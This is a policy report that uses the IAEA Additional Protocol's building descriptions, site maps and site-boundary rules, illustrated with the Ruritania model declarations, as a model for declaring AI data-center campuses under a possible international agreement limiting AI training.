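# Site and building descriptions under the IAEA Additional Protocol as a model for AI data-center campuses

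## Nuclear sites and AI campuses

The Additional Protocol is an agreement between a state and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the intergovernmental body that inspects civil nuclear programs. It strengthens an older inspection agreement and requires the state, among other things, to describe every building on each of its nuclear sites and supply a map. Inspectors use the descriptions to choose which buildings to visit, then compare what they find with what the state reported.

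An agreement to limit the development of artificial intelligence (AI) could include a requirement like the Additional Protocol's, under which states describe each building on a site. Companies train the largest AI models in data centers, which often occupy several buildings on one plot of land, with their own power and cooling equipment. States that agreed to such limits would want to know what each building is for, but they would first have to agree on the site's boundaries.

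### What safeguards check

Safeguards are the inspections, accounts and reports by which the IAEA checks that states do not divert nuclear material to weapons. The Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty (NPT) of 1970 requires every party without nuclear weapons to accept safeguards on all the nuclear material in its peaceful activities. The IAEA's Board of Governors, a body of member states, approved a standard text for the required safeguards agreements in 1971.

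The standard agreement works like an audit. The state declares its nuclear material and keeps accounts of it. Inspectors then check the accounts at "strategic points", which are places inside each declared plant that the state and the IAEA agreed on in advance.

An audit of this kind can show that a declaration is correct (everything listed is where the state says it is), but it is much less good at showing that the declaration is complete (nothing has been left off). Rosenthal, Saum-Manning and colleagues (2010) point out in *Review of the Negotiation of the Model Protocol*, a history written for the US Department of Energy, that the agreement required the IAEA to ensure both. But the agreement's detailed procedures dealt almost entirely with declared material, and inspectors had no routine access to the building next door. The IAEA could ask for a "special inspection" elsewhere, but states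 came to see these requests as confrontational. Before 1993 the agency had carried out only one, at the invitation of the Romanian government.

### What inspectors missed in Iraq

Iraq was a party to the NPT and had a standard safeguards agreement. It had declared three facilities at its Al Tuwaitha nuclear research center: two research reactors and a fuel fabrication laboratory. After the 1991 Gulf War, a UN Security Council resolution gave the IAEA far wider rights in Iraq. Its teams discovered that, elsewhere at the center, Iraqi scientists had separated plutonium, converted uranium into the compounds that enrichment requires, and built and operated equipment for enriching uranium with electromagnets. Some of this work took place in buildings next to ones under inspection. Iraq had never declared those locations, and IAEA inspectors had never visited them.

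Tuwaitha housed only the laboratory-scale part of the program. Iraq put the larger plants, including two for electromagnetic enrichment at Al Tarmiya and Ash Sharqat, on undeclared sites far from Tuwaitha. A full description of every building at Tuwaitha would not have revealed these plants; intelligence from other governments led inspectors to several of them. Site descriptions can therefore help expose a hidden laboratory beside a declared one, but not a plant on an undeclared site elsewhere. Iraq also had no firm duty to report the plants still under construction, because the rules at the time called for states to give the IAEA design information, which covers a plant's layout and purpose, only 180 days before nuclear material arrived. The IAEA tightened that rule in 1992.

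Two other cases from the same years involved buildings close to known plants. In North Korea, US satellite images showed two undeclared structures near the Yongbyon reprocessing plant that looked like stores for radioactive waste. The government said they were military and refused entry, even after the IAEA demanded a special inspection. In South Africa, which had joined the NPT in 1991 without mentioning its past weapons program, inspectors took an interest in an abandoned critical facility, a building for low-power experiments with nuclear fuel. Rosenthal and colleagues place it just outside the security fence of the Pelindaba nuclear site, so a map covering only the fenced area would have omitted it.

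### The Additional Protocol and its vocabulary

The IAEA began to review its safeguards in 1991 and had a draft of the Additional Protocol ready in June 1996. A committee open to all member states negotiated the text between July 1996 and April 1997, and the Board approved it in May 1997 as INFCIRC/540. The text is a model on which each state bases its own protocol. By March 2009, 90 parties to the NPT had concluded one.

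The protocol provides less evidence about the countries that matter most to AI. The NPT does not require its five recognized nuclear-weapon states to accept full safeguards, and their commitments under the protocol vary. According to Rosenthal and colleagues, the United States accepted all of the model protocol's measures, while China and Russia accepted only those relevant to their links with states without nuclear weapons. An AI agreement would have to bind the United States and China above all, and the cooperation of countries such as Japan or Canada with the nuclear rules is limited evidence of what the United States and China would accept at home.

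The IAEA's *Guidelines and Format for Preparation and Submission of Declarations* (2004) explains why states describe whole sites. A secret project near a declared plant could use the plant's trained staff, technology, equipment and services, and the site descriptions help provide assurance that none is doing so. The IAEA also uses the descriptions to plan visits, and checks them against the results of those visits and other information.

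A description commits the state to a statement that others can test, though it cannot detect anything by itself. If a state lists a building as general storage and an inspector finds hot cells inside (shielded rooms for handling highly radioactive material), the IAEA has a specific inconsistency to pursue. Before 1991, it would have had no statement about the building. A satellite image of a building that is missing from the state's site map also gives the IAEA an inconsistency to pursue.

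Four terms from the protocol recur throughout the subject:

- A facility is a reactor, a critical facility, one of several kinds of nuclear plant or a separate store. The term also covers any other place that customarily uses more than one effective kilogram of nuclear material. The effective kilogram is an accounting unit that counts plutonium at its full weight and uranium at less, depending on its enrichment.
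- A location outside facilities is a place that customarily uses one effective kilogram or less. A hospital may count as one because of the depleted uranium that shields a radiotherapy machine.
- A site is the area that a state delimits around a facility, or around certain locations outside facilities, together with co-located installations that provide or use essential services.
- Complementary access means the visits that the protocol permits beyond ordinary safeguards inspections. A state can ask for managed access, which protects its secrets, safety or security but must still let inspectors answer their question.

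Rosenthal and colleagues write that the IAEA has access to all points and all buildings inside a site. Elsewhere, it generally needs a question or an inconsistency to justify a visit. The state draws the site boundary, so it has the first say in which buildings it must describe and which ones inspectors can enter most easily.

### What an AI campus is

An accelerator is a chip, such as a graphics processing unit (GPU), specialized for training and running AI models. Technicians install accelerators in servers and stack the servers in racks. A data hall is a room or building that holds racks of servers. Data halls use a great deal of electricity, nearly all of which turns into heat, so they have substations, backup generators and cooling plant around them. There are also network rooms, workshops and offices. A campus is the whole group of data-center buildings and the structures that serve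 them. Like a nuclear site, a campus has a few buildings where the sensitive work happens and many more that support it.

The most detailed of the published proposals for AI agreements is a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that considers superintelligent AI a threat to human survival. The treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), would have the United States and China lead a coalition that caps the scale of AI training. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a working paper from the research organization RAND, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) leave the choice of rules open and examine how states could check compliance. The legal scholars Martin and Kelly (2026) argue in *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)* that limits on frontier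 AI can take a form that outsiders can verify and audit. In *Trust, but P(verify)*, Panda (2026) draws lessons for AI from the verification of nuclear arms agreements, including a tedious but critical one about definitions.

### Why inspectors might go there

The case for checking AI limits at data centers starts from the hardware, because software is easy to copy and hide. Accelerators are expensive and specialized, and Scher and colleagues note that frontier AI development takes thousands of them. Their draft bans training runs that use more than 10^24 arithmetic operations in total and requires approval and monitoring for those between 10^22 and 10^24. It also prohibits any "covered chip cluster" outside a monitored facility, defined as a set of chips with more computing capacity or memory than 16 Nvidia H100 accelerators. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025.

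The two limits work together. One H100 performs up to 989 trillion operations a second, so 16 perform up to about 1.6 × 10^16. At that speed, a run of 10^24 operations takes about two years, or four at a more realistic half speed. A campus with 10,000 H100s, also at half speed, would finish in under two and a half days. Breaking the training limit quickly therefore requires a large cluster, which needs a building with substantial power and cooling.

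The cluster limit is far smaller than a campus. One of the draft's examples of a covered cluster is three eight-chip servers in the same building, which would fit in a storeroom. Baker and colleagues target the use of thousands of chips for several months. The choice of threshold matters greatly for building descriptions, because an inspector could rule out most annexes by their size and power supply if the threshold were thousands of chips, but almost any building on a campus could hold a violation if it were 16. Scher and colleagues call their numbers best guesses, and they expect better algorithms to make models trained within a fixed limit more capable over time, which would add to the pressure for low thresholds.

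A "declarable cluster" here means a set of accelerators large enough to trigger duties under an AI agreement, whatever the threshold turns out to be. The term is coined for this report and does not come from a treaty. The nearest published equivalent, "covered chip cluster", includes chips, memory and network links. The draft's separate definition of AI hardware also includes networking equipment, power supplies and cooling equipment, which is closer to the idea of a campus and its services.

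The distinction between a correct declaration and a complete one also applies to AI data centers. Baker and colleagues divide verification into checking that declared uses of computing power follow the rules and checking that there are no undeclared uses. The second task requires accounting for everything that known data centers do and ruling out hidden ones. A campus description could help to expose an unlisted data hall on a known campus, similar to the secret laboratories at Tuwaitha, but would be of little use in finding a secret data center in another province, similar to Al Tarmiya.

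Verification may also have to rely heavily on physical inspection at first. Baker and colleagues judge that it will probably be possible to circumvent chips' security features and attached monitoring devices until research makes substantial progress. In *Recent work on AI workload verification* (December 2026), the blogger David (in Somerville), who disclaims expertise, similarly concludes that a treaty to pause training now would probably mean shutting down data centers and relying on means such as inspectors and satellites. A reliable list of buildings is a basic tool for inspections and satellite monitoring.

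### What states have agreed so far

No report has surfaced of a state accepting a duty to declare its data centers to another state or to an international inspectorate, though governments have moved toward talks on AI. The nearest developments are between the United States and China. After a summit in Washington in September 2026, the two countries agreed to set up a channel for AI-related incidents and planned a dialogue on AI for November (Wu, *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel*, Associated Press, 2026). Their presidents met again in Shenzhen on November 19. President Trump said he favored "at least minimum guardrails" and that the two had not discussed a definition (*US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit*, BigGo Finance, 2026). US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent described a more specific understanding, that a human should always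 take part in military decisions that use AI. The Reuters report on that understanding mentions no inspection of data centers (*Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, AsiaOne, 2026).

Other arrangements have different parties or purposes. In September 2026, President Trump and the heads of leading AI companies signed a pact that includes independent audits, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026), but the pact is voluntary and creates no obligation between states. China Daily's *Agreement on global AI organization signed* (2026) reported in July on a new international body, and a body of that kind might one day receive declarations. The absence of news about a duty to report data centers is weak evidence that none exists, since summit statements are short and such a duty could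 sit in a national regulation that attracts little attention abroad.

An AI agreement that borrowed from the Additional Protocol would need its own rules for campuses, with the nuclear text as a precedent. Those rules would have to specify which buildings a state must describe and what the description allows an inspector to do.

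## What a nuclear site declaration contains

In two sentences, Article 2.a.(iii) of the Additional Protocol requires a map and only a general description of each building. The description must include the building's use and, if the use does not make them apparent, its contents. The article does not mention floor area, building numbers, map scales or coordinates.

Those details come from the IAEA's 2004 guidelines, which are advisory. Only the protocol binds a state, although the difference seems to have mattered little in practice. The IAEA published its first guidelines in August 1997, and with minor exceptions every state that submitted declarations before 2004 followed them. Agency staff began revising the guidelines in mid-2002 and consulted states on the changes, with the last meeting held in London in October 2003.

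The 2004 edition still appears to be current, as the IAEA's publications page gives no later date for it. The IAEA's *Guidance for States Implementing Comprehensive Safeguards Agreements and Additional Protocols* (2016), which has no legal status either, refers states to the guidelines for help with site declarations.

### One declaration per site, one entry per building

A site declaration is one of eight kinds of initial declaration that a state submits. The others cover subjects such as uranium mines, the manufacture of centrifuges and research that does not involve nuclear material. The state makes a separate declaration for each site, so a state with five sites would normally submit 12 declarations, five for the sites and one for each of the other seven kinds.

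Each site declaration has a header that identifies the state, its safeguards agreement, the site and the date on which the information was correct. Below the header is a table with one row, or entry, for each building. Temporary buildings and other relevant structures need entries too. The table has six columns:

- The entry number, which starts again at 1 in each declaration.
- References to related entries. Declaration numbers run in sequence through everything that a state submits, so "3-21" always means entry 21 of the state's third declaration.
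- The facility code, if the building is part of a facility or a location outside facilities.
- The building's number or name, which should match a label on the map.
- The general description. It covers the number of floors, the approximate total floor area (or the building's dimensions), the use and, where the use does not reveal them, the main contents.
- Comments, which are optional.

Under the rule on contents, a state does not have to list what is obvious from a building's stated use. A building described as "cafeteria" needs no further explanation, but one described as "radioisotope production" does, because a reader could not tell from those words whether it has hot cells.

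States do not have to report a building's past uses, but the IAEA encourages them to, particularly if the building once held nuclear material. Inspectors may take environmental samples at any building on a site, and the samples can reveal nuclear work that ended long ago. The IAEA points out in its 2016 guidance that such a result may lead it to ask the state for an explanation. A line about the building's history could provide that explanation in advance.

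For a facility's buildings, the state can refer to design information it has already given the IAEA, as long as that information is still accurate. The most sensitive buildings on a site may therefore have the shortest entries, and most of what the IAEA learns from a site declaration concerns the buildings around them.

### What the map shows

The IAEA asks for a current map or diagram that shows the exact boundary of the site, all buildings and other structures, and features such as roads, railways and rivers. The map should show its scale and which way is north. If possible, the state should also give the geographical coordinates of at least one point, to help the IAEA find the buildings on other maps and satellite images.

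One point is enough to locate everything else on the map because the scale and north arrow fix its distance and direction from that point. An analyst can lay the map over a satellite image and check that every roof falls on a labeled building. A roof without a label means the state left the building out or built it after drawing the map. The analyst can also compare the size of each roof with the declared floor area and number of floors.

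Satellite images cannot confirm what a building is used for and do not show basements, so the IAEA relies on the written description for both until an inspector visits.

### Ruritania's two sites

The guidelines include model declarations from a fictional state, Ruritania. The site declaration for its nuclear research center has 26 entries, and the one for its nuclear power station has 13. The table below gives a selection.

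| Site | Building | Size | Declared use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research center | RA-9 | Two floors, 1,200 m² | Central receiving and stores |
| Research center | RA-10 | Three floors, 1,500 m² | Physics and life sciences support |
| Research center | RA-12 | One floor, 1,100 m² | Cafeteria, with a store |
| Research center | RA-18 | One floor, 1,070 m² | Enrichment development, including centrifuge manufacturing |
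| Research center | RA-19 | Two floors, 460 m² | Mechanical and optical workshops |
| Power station | 6 | One floor, 300 m² | Water treatment |
| Power station | 7 | One floor, 360 m² | Pump house: electric pumps with diesel backup |
| Power station | 8 | One floor, 700 m² | Electrical substation |
| Power station | 9 | 2,000 m² | Switchyard |

Only five of the research center's 26 entries have a code for a facility or a location outside facilities. The others include offices, waste treatment buildings, a heating plant, a visitor center and four security gates. It is hard to tell what happens in these buildings from their size. For example, the cafeteria and the centrifuge building each have one floor, and the cafeteria is slightly larger. They could look much the same from above, so the IAEA depends heavily on the declared use to tell them apart.

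Some declared uses are more informative than others. An inspector could check "cafeteria" at a glance, but "physics and life sciences support", which describes two buildings totalling 2,400 m², would fit almost any laboratory. If a description is too vague, the IAEA can ask the state to amplify or clarify it under Article 2.c of the protocol, and it routinely does. The same procedure would deal with errors, such as a small one in the model entry for a building where irradiated fuel is examined. The entry gives a total area of 850 m², but the areas of the two floors add up to 750 m².

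The power station is easier to understand. Most of its buildings have a single function, and some, such as the switchyard, would be recognizable from the air. Three buildings (for the reactor and spent fuel, the turbines, and services) account for about two-thirds of the declared area. The power house has room for more turbines than the station has. The reactor's entry refers to Ruritania's ten-year nuclear plan, which includes a second reactor at the same site, so inspectors who found the empty space would already have an explanation.

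An AI campus would have support buildings like the power station's, but it could also have large, plain buildings that are hard to tell apart from outside, like those at the research center.

Building RA-18, where the centrifuges are made, is the best illustration of how the references work. According to its entry, a government laboratory called the Advanced Projects Agency leases about a third of the space, and managed access may apply in some areas. The entry does not describe the tenant's work. For that, the reader has to follow two references:

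- Reference 2-1 leads to Ruritania's declaration on research, which lists a feasibility study on enriching uranium with lasers. The Advanced Projects Agency is carrying it out in RA-18.
- Reference 5-1 leads to the declaration on manufacturing. A company called Rotating Machines Inc. makes rotor tubes and assembles centrifuges in the same building, for a pilot enrichment plant elsewhere on the site. It can produce about 200 a year and made 20 in the period covered.

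The building therefore houses a private manufacturer and a government laboratory, working on two different enrichment methods. The IAEA could compare the number of centrifuges made in RA-18 with the number installed in the pilot plant, and ask about any that were missing. It could not make this check from the building's description alone.

### Deadlines and updates

Article 3 of the Additional Protocol sets binding deadlines for site declarations. A state must submit its first declarations within 180 days of the protocol's entry into force, then an update by 15 May each year covering the previous calendar year. Ruritania's protocol entered into force on 30 April 2001, so its first declarations were due by 27 October. It prepared them on 14 October, and they describe the sites as of 1 October.

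An update covers only what has changed. For any building with new information, the state rewrites the whole entry and refers to the old one. Entries left out of the update remain valid. If nothing has changed at a site, the state must still tell the IAEA, so it cannot pass off a missed report as a year without changes. States can send corrections at any time.

Ruritania's first updates are dated 2 May 2002. The power station's update consists of a header with the words "No change". The research center's has a single entry, for RA-18, where the Advanced Projects Agency has expanded its work and now leases half of the building instead of a third, an increase of about 180 m².

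Ruritania's other declarations do not explain the expansion. Its research update, prepared on the same day, extends the second phase of the laser study, but that phase takes place at the Advanced Projects Agency's headquarters. The update contains nothing new about the first phase, which is the one in RA-18. The IAEA may not have intended this gap in its example, but an analyst who read the two updates together would have good reason to ask what the extra space was for.

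The yearly cycle also allows long delays. If a state turned a storeroom into a workshop on 1 January, it would not have to report the change until 15 May of the following year, more than 16 months later. For facilities, the IAEA expects to hear of significant design changes as soon as the decision to make them is made. The delay therefore mainly affects support buildings, which site declarations were meant to show the IAEA.

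### Who collects the facts

The protocol makes the state responsible for the declaration, but operators, owners and tenants hold much of the information. Whether a building belongs in the declaration does not depend on who owns it, and the IAEA expects many sites to include buildings that belong to different parties, so someone has to gather information from all of them.

In the European Union, this is the job of a "site representative". The European Atomic Energy Community (Euratom) has its own safeguards system, whose current rules are in the European Commission's *Commission Regulation (Euratom) 2025/974 on the application of Euratom safeguards* (2025). These rules replaced a 2005 regulation and, according to the European Commission (2025), took effect on 6 July 2025. Each member state without nuclear weapons must designate a person, company or other body to represent each site.

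The site representative sends the declaration to the Commission within 120 days of the protocol's entry into force in that country, and an update by 1 April each year. The initial deadline is 60 days before the IAEA's and the annual one about six weeks before, which leaves time for checks. If the Commission asks for further details, it must receive them within 15 days.

The site representative is responsible for collecting the information and submitting it on time, but not for whether it is correct and complete. The operators of the nuclear installations are responsible for that, except for buildings that do not involve nuclear material, which are the member state's responsibility. If Ruritania were in the EU, the operator would be responsible for the description of the reactor and the government for the description of the cafeteria. This division makes sense because a reactor operator may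 have no authority over a neighboring building and no way to check what its occupants are doing.

The Euratom form has nearly the same columns as the IAEA's, but in place of the facility code it has a code for the "material balance area", a zone for which the operator keeps accounts of the nuclear material that enters and leaves. EU law also requires the description to include any past uses that could help the European Commission interpret other information, such as the results of environmental sampling. This detail is optional under the IAEA's guidelines.

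The United States collects its information directly from the sites through the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's rules for civilian nuclear sites require building descriptions only at the sites of facilities that the IAEA has selected from a list of eligible US facilities. The bureau's *Form AP-C* must be completed for every building on such a site.

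The form is more demanding than the IAEA's guidelines. It requires the area of each floor, starting with the basements, and all earlier nuclear-related uses. It also has a box for buildings removed since the last report. But it has no question about contents, which the protocol requires a state to describe when they are not apparent from a building's use. The site would have to describe them in its answer about use or on a continuation sheet.

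A second form, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Form AP-B*, covers the site as a whole. The site must attach a scale map, give the latitude and longitude of its center, and name two people the government can reach by telephone at any hour. Voicemail is not acceptable, because the Nuclear Regulatory Commission has to notify the site immediately when the IAEA requests complementary access.

US sites report by 31 January each year, three and a half months before the IAEA's deadline, and can use a short "No Changes Report" if nothing has changed. The work appears to be modest. The Bureau of Industry and Security estimated in its *Report Handbook for Sites of IAEA-Selected Facilities* that about 129 respondents would spend a total of 844 hours a year on reports under the protocol, at a cost of $43,205, or about six and a half hours and $335 each. The estimate covers all the protocol's reports,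 including those from places that do not have to describe any buildings, so a large site with dozens of buildings could need considerably more time.

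## Where a nuclear site ends

A state has to describe every building on a nuclear site, so the length of its declaration depends on where the site ends. Article 18.b of the Additional Protocol defines a site but leaves the state to set the boundary. The IAEA and the European Commission have each published advice on this, and they differ most over ordinary support buildings such as substations and computing centers.

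The boundary also affects which buildings inspectors can enter most easily. Operators and their neighbors therefore have reasons to want a small site, while the IAEA has reasons to want a larger one.

### The definition in Article 18.b

A site is the area around a place that uses or once used nuclear material. The place can be a facility, such as a reactor, or a location outside facilities, such as a small laboratory. Nuclear research without nuclear material does not create a site by itself.

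The site is the area that the state "delimited" in its design information for that place. States supply this information on the Design Information Questionnaire, which already required a plan of the site and its perimeter before the protocol existed. A state with declared facilities would therefore have had a boundary on file when it joined.

The definition then adds some of the neighbors. An installation "co-located" with the facility or location also belongs to the site if it is there "for the provision or use of essential services". Article 18.b gives three examples:

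- Hot cells for processing irradiated materials that do not contain nuclear material.
- Installations for treating, storing and disposing of waste.
- Buildings associated with the manufacturing activities in Annex I of the protocol. The annex lists 15 activities, such as making centrifuge rotor tubes or reactor control rods.

A state cannot shrink a site by drawing its boundary tightly around the reactor, because it would still have to include a waste plant next door.

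The wording of Article 18.b makes it difficult to tell where a site ends. The definition sets no distance for "co-located" and does not mention fences, roads or property lines. It also does not specify what a service must be "essential" to. Its three examples are all closely connected to nuclear work, which suggests a narrow meaning, but they follow the word "including", so other services can count too.

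The words "or use" extend the site to buildings that provide nothing to it but depend on its services, such as a private laboratory that sends its radioactive waste to the reactor's treatment plant. The main risk that site declarations address is a secret project that relies on a declared plant, and such a project would also use services rather than provide them.

### Two official readings

In its 2004 guidelines, the IAEA interprets "essential services" as services essential to the site's nuclear activities. It lists co-located installations that a site should include: hot cells, waste and decontamination facilities, training centers, electrical substations, water treatment, storage for shielded casks, cooling towers, mechanical workshops and general stores. A site should also include any co-located building that houses research or manufacturing reported elsewhere in the state's declarations.

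Substations and sewage plants that are not co-located with the facility can be left out of the site description, because the IAEA regards them as normal utilities. A substation beside the turbine hall needs an entry, but one three kilometers away does not, even if the reactor depends on it just as heavily.

Most of the IAEA's list is older than the protocol. The agency's secretariat included a nearly identical list in a 1996 outline for the Board of Governors. Rosenthal and colleagues reproduce the outline in the second volume of their negotiating history. The 2004 version adds cooling towers and drops marshalling yards, where railway wagons are sorted. It also softens the instruction from what a site "must" include to what it "should" include.

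Both versions of the list refer to "services", but the binding definition refers to "essential services". The IAEA's list may therefore be wider than the protocol requires, and a state that did not want to declare a general store could argue that the store is useful but not essential.

The European Commission issued its own non-binding guidelines for applying the 2005 Euratom safeguards regulation in its *Commission Recommendation of 15 December 2005*. The guidelines record understandings that the Commission had reached in talks with interested parties. They suggest asking whether a building near a nuclear installation is functionally related to the site's "nuclear mission".

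The European Commission counts hot cells, waste installations and Annex I manufacturing as essential services if the nuclear mission needs them, because these are the buildings that could in principle house secret nuclear work. It decides case by case on other services, including utilities, engineering and scientific support, computing, and some administrative and staff services, such as training. These count as part of the site if they serve only its nuclear core, the installation or installations at its center.

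The Commission wanted sites to be large enough for the IAEA to conclude that nothing was hidden there. But it saw no reason to include buildings that did not contribute to the nuclear mission, since the protocol put new obligations on building owners.

The Commission quotes the definition as covering only the "provision" of essential services and omits "or use", which weakens its reading. A laboratory that relied on the site's waste plant but contributed nothing to the nuclear mission would fall outside the Commission's test, although the protocol's wording could include it.

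At Ruritania's research center, the difference could affect 16 of the 26 entries. These 16 cover offices, stores, workshops, security gates and similar buildings, with about 10,400 m² of floor space, and would need case-by-case decisions under the Commission's approach. Of the other ten entries, five belong to a facility or a location outside facilities. The remaining five are for waste plants, a hot-cell building and the building where centrifuges are made, all of which fit the Commission's idea of essential services.

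Ruritania's power station would raise fewer questions because nearly everything there exists to run one reactor. The two readings should therefore produce almost the same site. They diverge where nuclear and non-nuclear work share services.

### A substation, a computing center and a canteen

The table applies both readings to three kinds of building that are next to a reactor but outside the boundary in its design information. The results are interpretations of the advice, not rulings by either body.

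| Building | IAEA's 2004 guidelines | Commission's 2005 recommendation |
|---|---|---|
| Substation that supplies only the reactor site | Include | Include |
| Substation that also supplies a town | Include | Case by case, with no clear duty to include |
| Computing center that works only for the reactor | Include if the nuclear activities depend on it | Include |
| Computing center shared with a university | Include if the nuclear activities depend on it | Case by case, with no clear duty to include |
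| Canteen for reactor staff only | Probably leave out | Probably include |
| Canteen shared with a business park | Leave out | Probably leave out |

The IAEA and the Commission disagree most clearly about shared substations. The IAEA lists co-located substations regardless of who else they supply. For the Commission, the other customers matter because a substation that supplies them no longer serves the nuclear core exclusively.

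The Commission's test is easier to apply, since a list of customers would settle most cases, but it is also easier to avoid. An operator could remove the strongest reason to include a substation by connecting one outside customer to it, without any change in the reactor's needs. A shared substation may also hide a secret project better than an exclusive one, because a new load would be harder to notice among several customers.

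The IAEA gives computing services and training centers as examples of installations that may stand next to a site, outside what people would normally regard as its edge, and still provide an essential service. The state should include them in the site if they do. For a computing center, this depends on what the computers do. There would be a good case for including a center that a reactor's operators needed to plan its fuel loading, but not one that only stored old payroll records.

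Canteens do not appear on the IAEA's list, and feeding people is not strictly essential to nuclear activities. But a canteen that serves only reactor staff could pass the Commission's test as a staff service that exclusively serves the nuclear core. The Commission's reading is therefore not narrower than the IAEA's for every building, although an official could still object that a canteen contributes nothing to a nuclear mission.

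Ruritania nonetheless declares a cafeteria on each of its two sites. Both cafeterias are inside the area the state delimited, where the protocol requires a description of every building, whatever its purpose. The question of essential services matters mainly for buildings outside that area and for states deciding whether to redraw its boundary.

### Owners, gaps and fences

Despite these differences, the IAEA and the European Commission agree that ownership does not decide whether a building is part of a site. A state therefore cannot exclude a waste plant from a site by selling the plant to a contractor.

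A site can also consist of separate areas. The IAEA expects the vast majority of sites to be continuous, but a site may have changed over time, or an essential service may be some distance from the plant. The Commission also prefers a single area but accepts two if their buildings work together. In that case, it recommends that the declaration include a document explaining what the buildings between the two areas are for.

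Both bodies want states to explain odd exclusions, and the IAEA gives the example of a boundary that appears to have been changed to leave out one building. The IAEA also recommends an explanation if a site in two or more parts differs from the one in the state's earlier design information. An explanation gives the IAEA something specific to check, though it does not prove that an exclusion is justified.

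The Commission adds that a fence does not automatically determine the boundary. The IAEA's secretariat had placed more weight on fences in 1996. According to its outline, the site was normally the area inside the external perimeter fence, and the boundary should run on or close to any security barrier. The IAEA did not repeat this rule in its 2004 guidelines.

A fence is easy to find on a satellite image, but operators build fences to keep intruders out. They may have no reason to fence in a training center or a disused building, such as the abandoned critical facility at Pelindaba.

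### Ruritania's three sold buildings

In the IAEA's example of an unusual exclusion, Ruritania's new boundary leaves out three buildings beside its research center (B-1, B-2 and B-3) that were inside the boundary in its earlier design information.

Scientists once used these buildings to study how to mine, mill and refine Ruritania's low-grade uranium ore, which contained less than 50 parts per million of uranium. The work stopped when it became clear that extraction would cost more than the uranium was worth. Ruritania then sold the buildings to private companies. Bioengineering researchers now occupy B-2 and B-3, and solid-state physicists occupy B-1.

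Ruritania explains this in an attachment labeled "not part of declaration". It adds that the owners are willing to meet the IAEA and address any concerns, but consider their work highly proprietary.

The change of use is a better reason for the exclusion than the sale, because ownership is not a criterion and neither bioengineering nor solid-state physics appears to serve the center's nuclear work. The buildings' history does not keep them on the site either. The IAEA considers it important for states to describe nearby buildings that once housed nuclear-related activities, but it does not count them as part of the site for that reason alone.

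The attachment does not mention whether the companies still use the center's services, such as its heating plant or waste treatment. Shared heating would be a weak reason to count the buildings as part of the site again, but if the companies sent radioactive waste to the center for treatment, they would be using a service that Article 18.b names.

The attachment also omits the buildings' floor areas and number of floors, which a normal declaration would include, but it does give their past and present uses. The IAEA learns enough to ask sensible questions, and the owners avoid the annual updates and easier IAEA access that apply to buildings on a site.

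### Universities and former research centers

It is difficult to decide where a nuclear site ends at a university, because nuclear and non-nuclear work can share a building or occupy neighboring ones. The IAEA also mentions former nuclear research centers that now do mainly other work. In both cases, it advises states to declare the buildings relevant to the site's nuclear activities and to provide information about other nearby buildings separately, in an attachment or another agreed form.

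The University of Ruritania example shows that nuclear research does not make a place a site unless nuclear material is present. The university's engineering school is developing an oven for making nuclear fuel pellets in the McGrath Building, at 401 Macron Drive. Its chemical engineers are designing a reprocessing system in the Toth Building, at 410 Macron Drive. Ruritania lists both projects and their addresses in its research declarations, but it does not declare a site at the university.

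If the university had a small research reactor next to these two buildings, the reactor would create a site. The site would include both buildings, because the IAEA wants a site to include co-located buildings that house declared fuel-cycle research. The state would then have to describe and map both buildings, even though the projects in them would be the same.

An old research center may have the opposite problem, with small amounts of nuclear material spread across many buildings. The European Commission automatically counts a building as part of the site if the operator has declared that it has a "key measurement point", a place where staff measure nuclear material for the accounts. The building remains part of the site even if the material has gone.

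To simplify matters, the Commission suggests that such a center move its material to one place and revise its design information. This is a legitimate way to shrink a site, and it could also make the material easier to inspect. But it lets an operator change the site's boundary by moving material. If the site declaration and the design information then disagree, the Commission expects at least a request for clarification.

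### Single rooms and closed-down plants

A site can be as small as a room. If a hospital counts as a location outside facilities only because a radiotherapy machine contains uranium shielding, describing the whole hospital would be excessive, so the IAEA allows the site to consist of one or several rooms.

The IAEA would prefer the state to request that the uranium be exempted from safeguards, as material in non-nuclear use, rather than create such a site. A place with only exempted material is no longer a location outside facilities, although the state may still have to report the material under another part of the protocol. For fuel-cycle work, the European Commission recommends that a site be no smaller than one building. The IAEA takes a similar view of sites with a facility and of most sites where small amounts of material have a nuclear use.

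This limit prevents a state from declaring the laboratory where it keeps its uranium but not the workshop across the corridor. A hospital is less of a concern, because people in the neighboring rooms are unlikely to have the skills or equipment to make nuclear fuel.

A closed-down plant keeps its site until it is decommissioned. Under Article 18.d, a plant is closed down when operations have stopped and the nuclear material is gone, but the plant has not yet been decommissioned. Such a plant may still have working equipment, and the secretariat's outline, as reproduced by Rosenthal and colleagues, describes visits to check that closed-down plants have not been restarted for undeclared work.

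For safeguards purposes, decommissioning a plant means removing its essential equipment and structures or making them inoperable. The land does not have to be restored to its original condition. Although a state can draw a site's boundary by itself, it remains a site until the state declares the plant decommissioned and the IAEA agrees.

The rules are lighter for closed-down locations that used one effective kilogram or less of nuclear material. Such a location remains a site only if it has hot cells or was once used for work related to conversion, enrichment, fuel fabrication or reprocessing. A hospital that has returned its uranium shielding would normally stop being a site immediately.

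According to the European Commission, a site cannot exist without an installation. Support buildings therefore stop being part of a site when its last installation is decommissioned. A substation beside a former reactor, for example, would no longer need an entry unless the site still had another nuclear installation.

### Asking about places outside the site

Under Article 2.b.(ii), the IAEA can ask about any place outside the state's declared site boundary that it considers might be "functionally related" to the site's activities. The state must then make every reasonable effort to describe what happens there and identify who is doing it.

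The IAEA starts the procedure by making a specific request, indicating how urgent the matter is and proposing a time for consultations. The state replies with an entry for each activity, covering the type and approximate size of the buildings, the work done in them and the organization responsible. If the reply does not resolve the question, the IAEA can use it to plan a visit.

In the guidelines' example, the IAEA sends Ruritania a request dated 25 March 2002, and the state replies on 28 April. The reply covers three places:

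- A private company makes precision machine tools in a 600 m² building, 2.4 km south of the research center. It would want to cover some equipment during a visit.
- The state railway stores heavy-duty transport casks in two warehouses of about 800 m² each, also 2.4 km south of the research center.
- A private company makes corrosion-resistant steel vessels for the chemical industry in two buildings, 7.8 km south of the power station.

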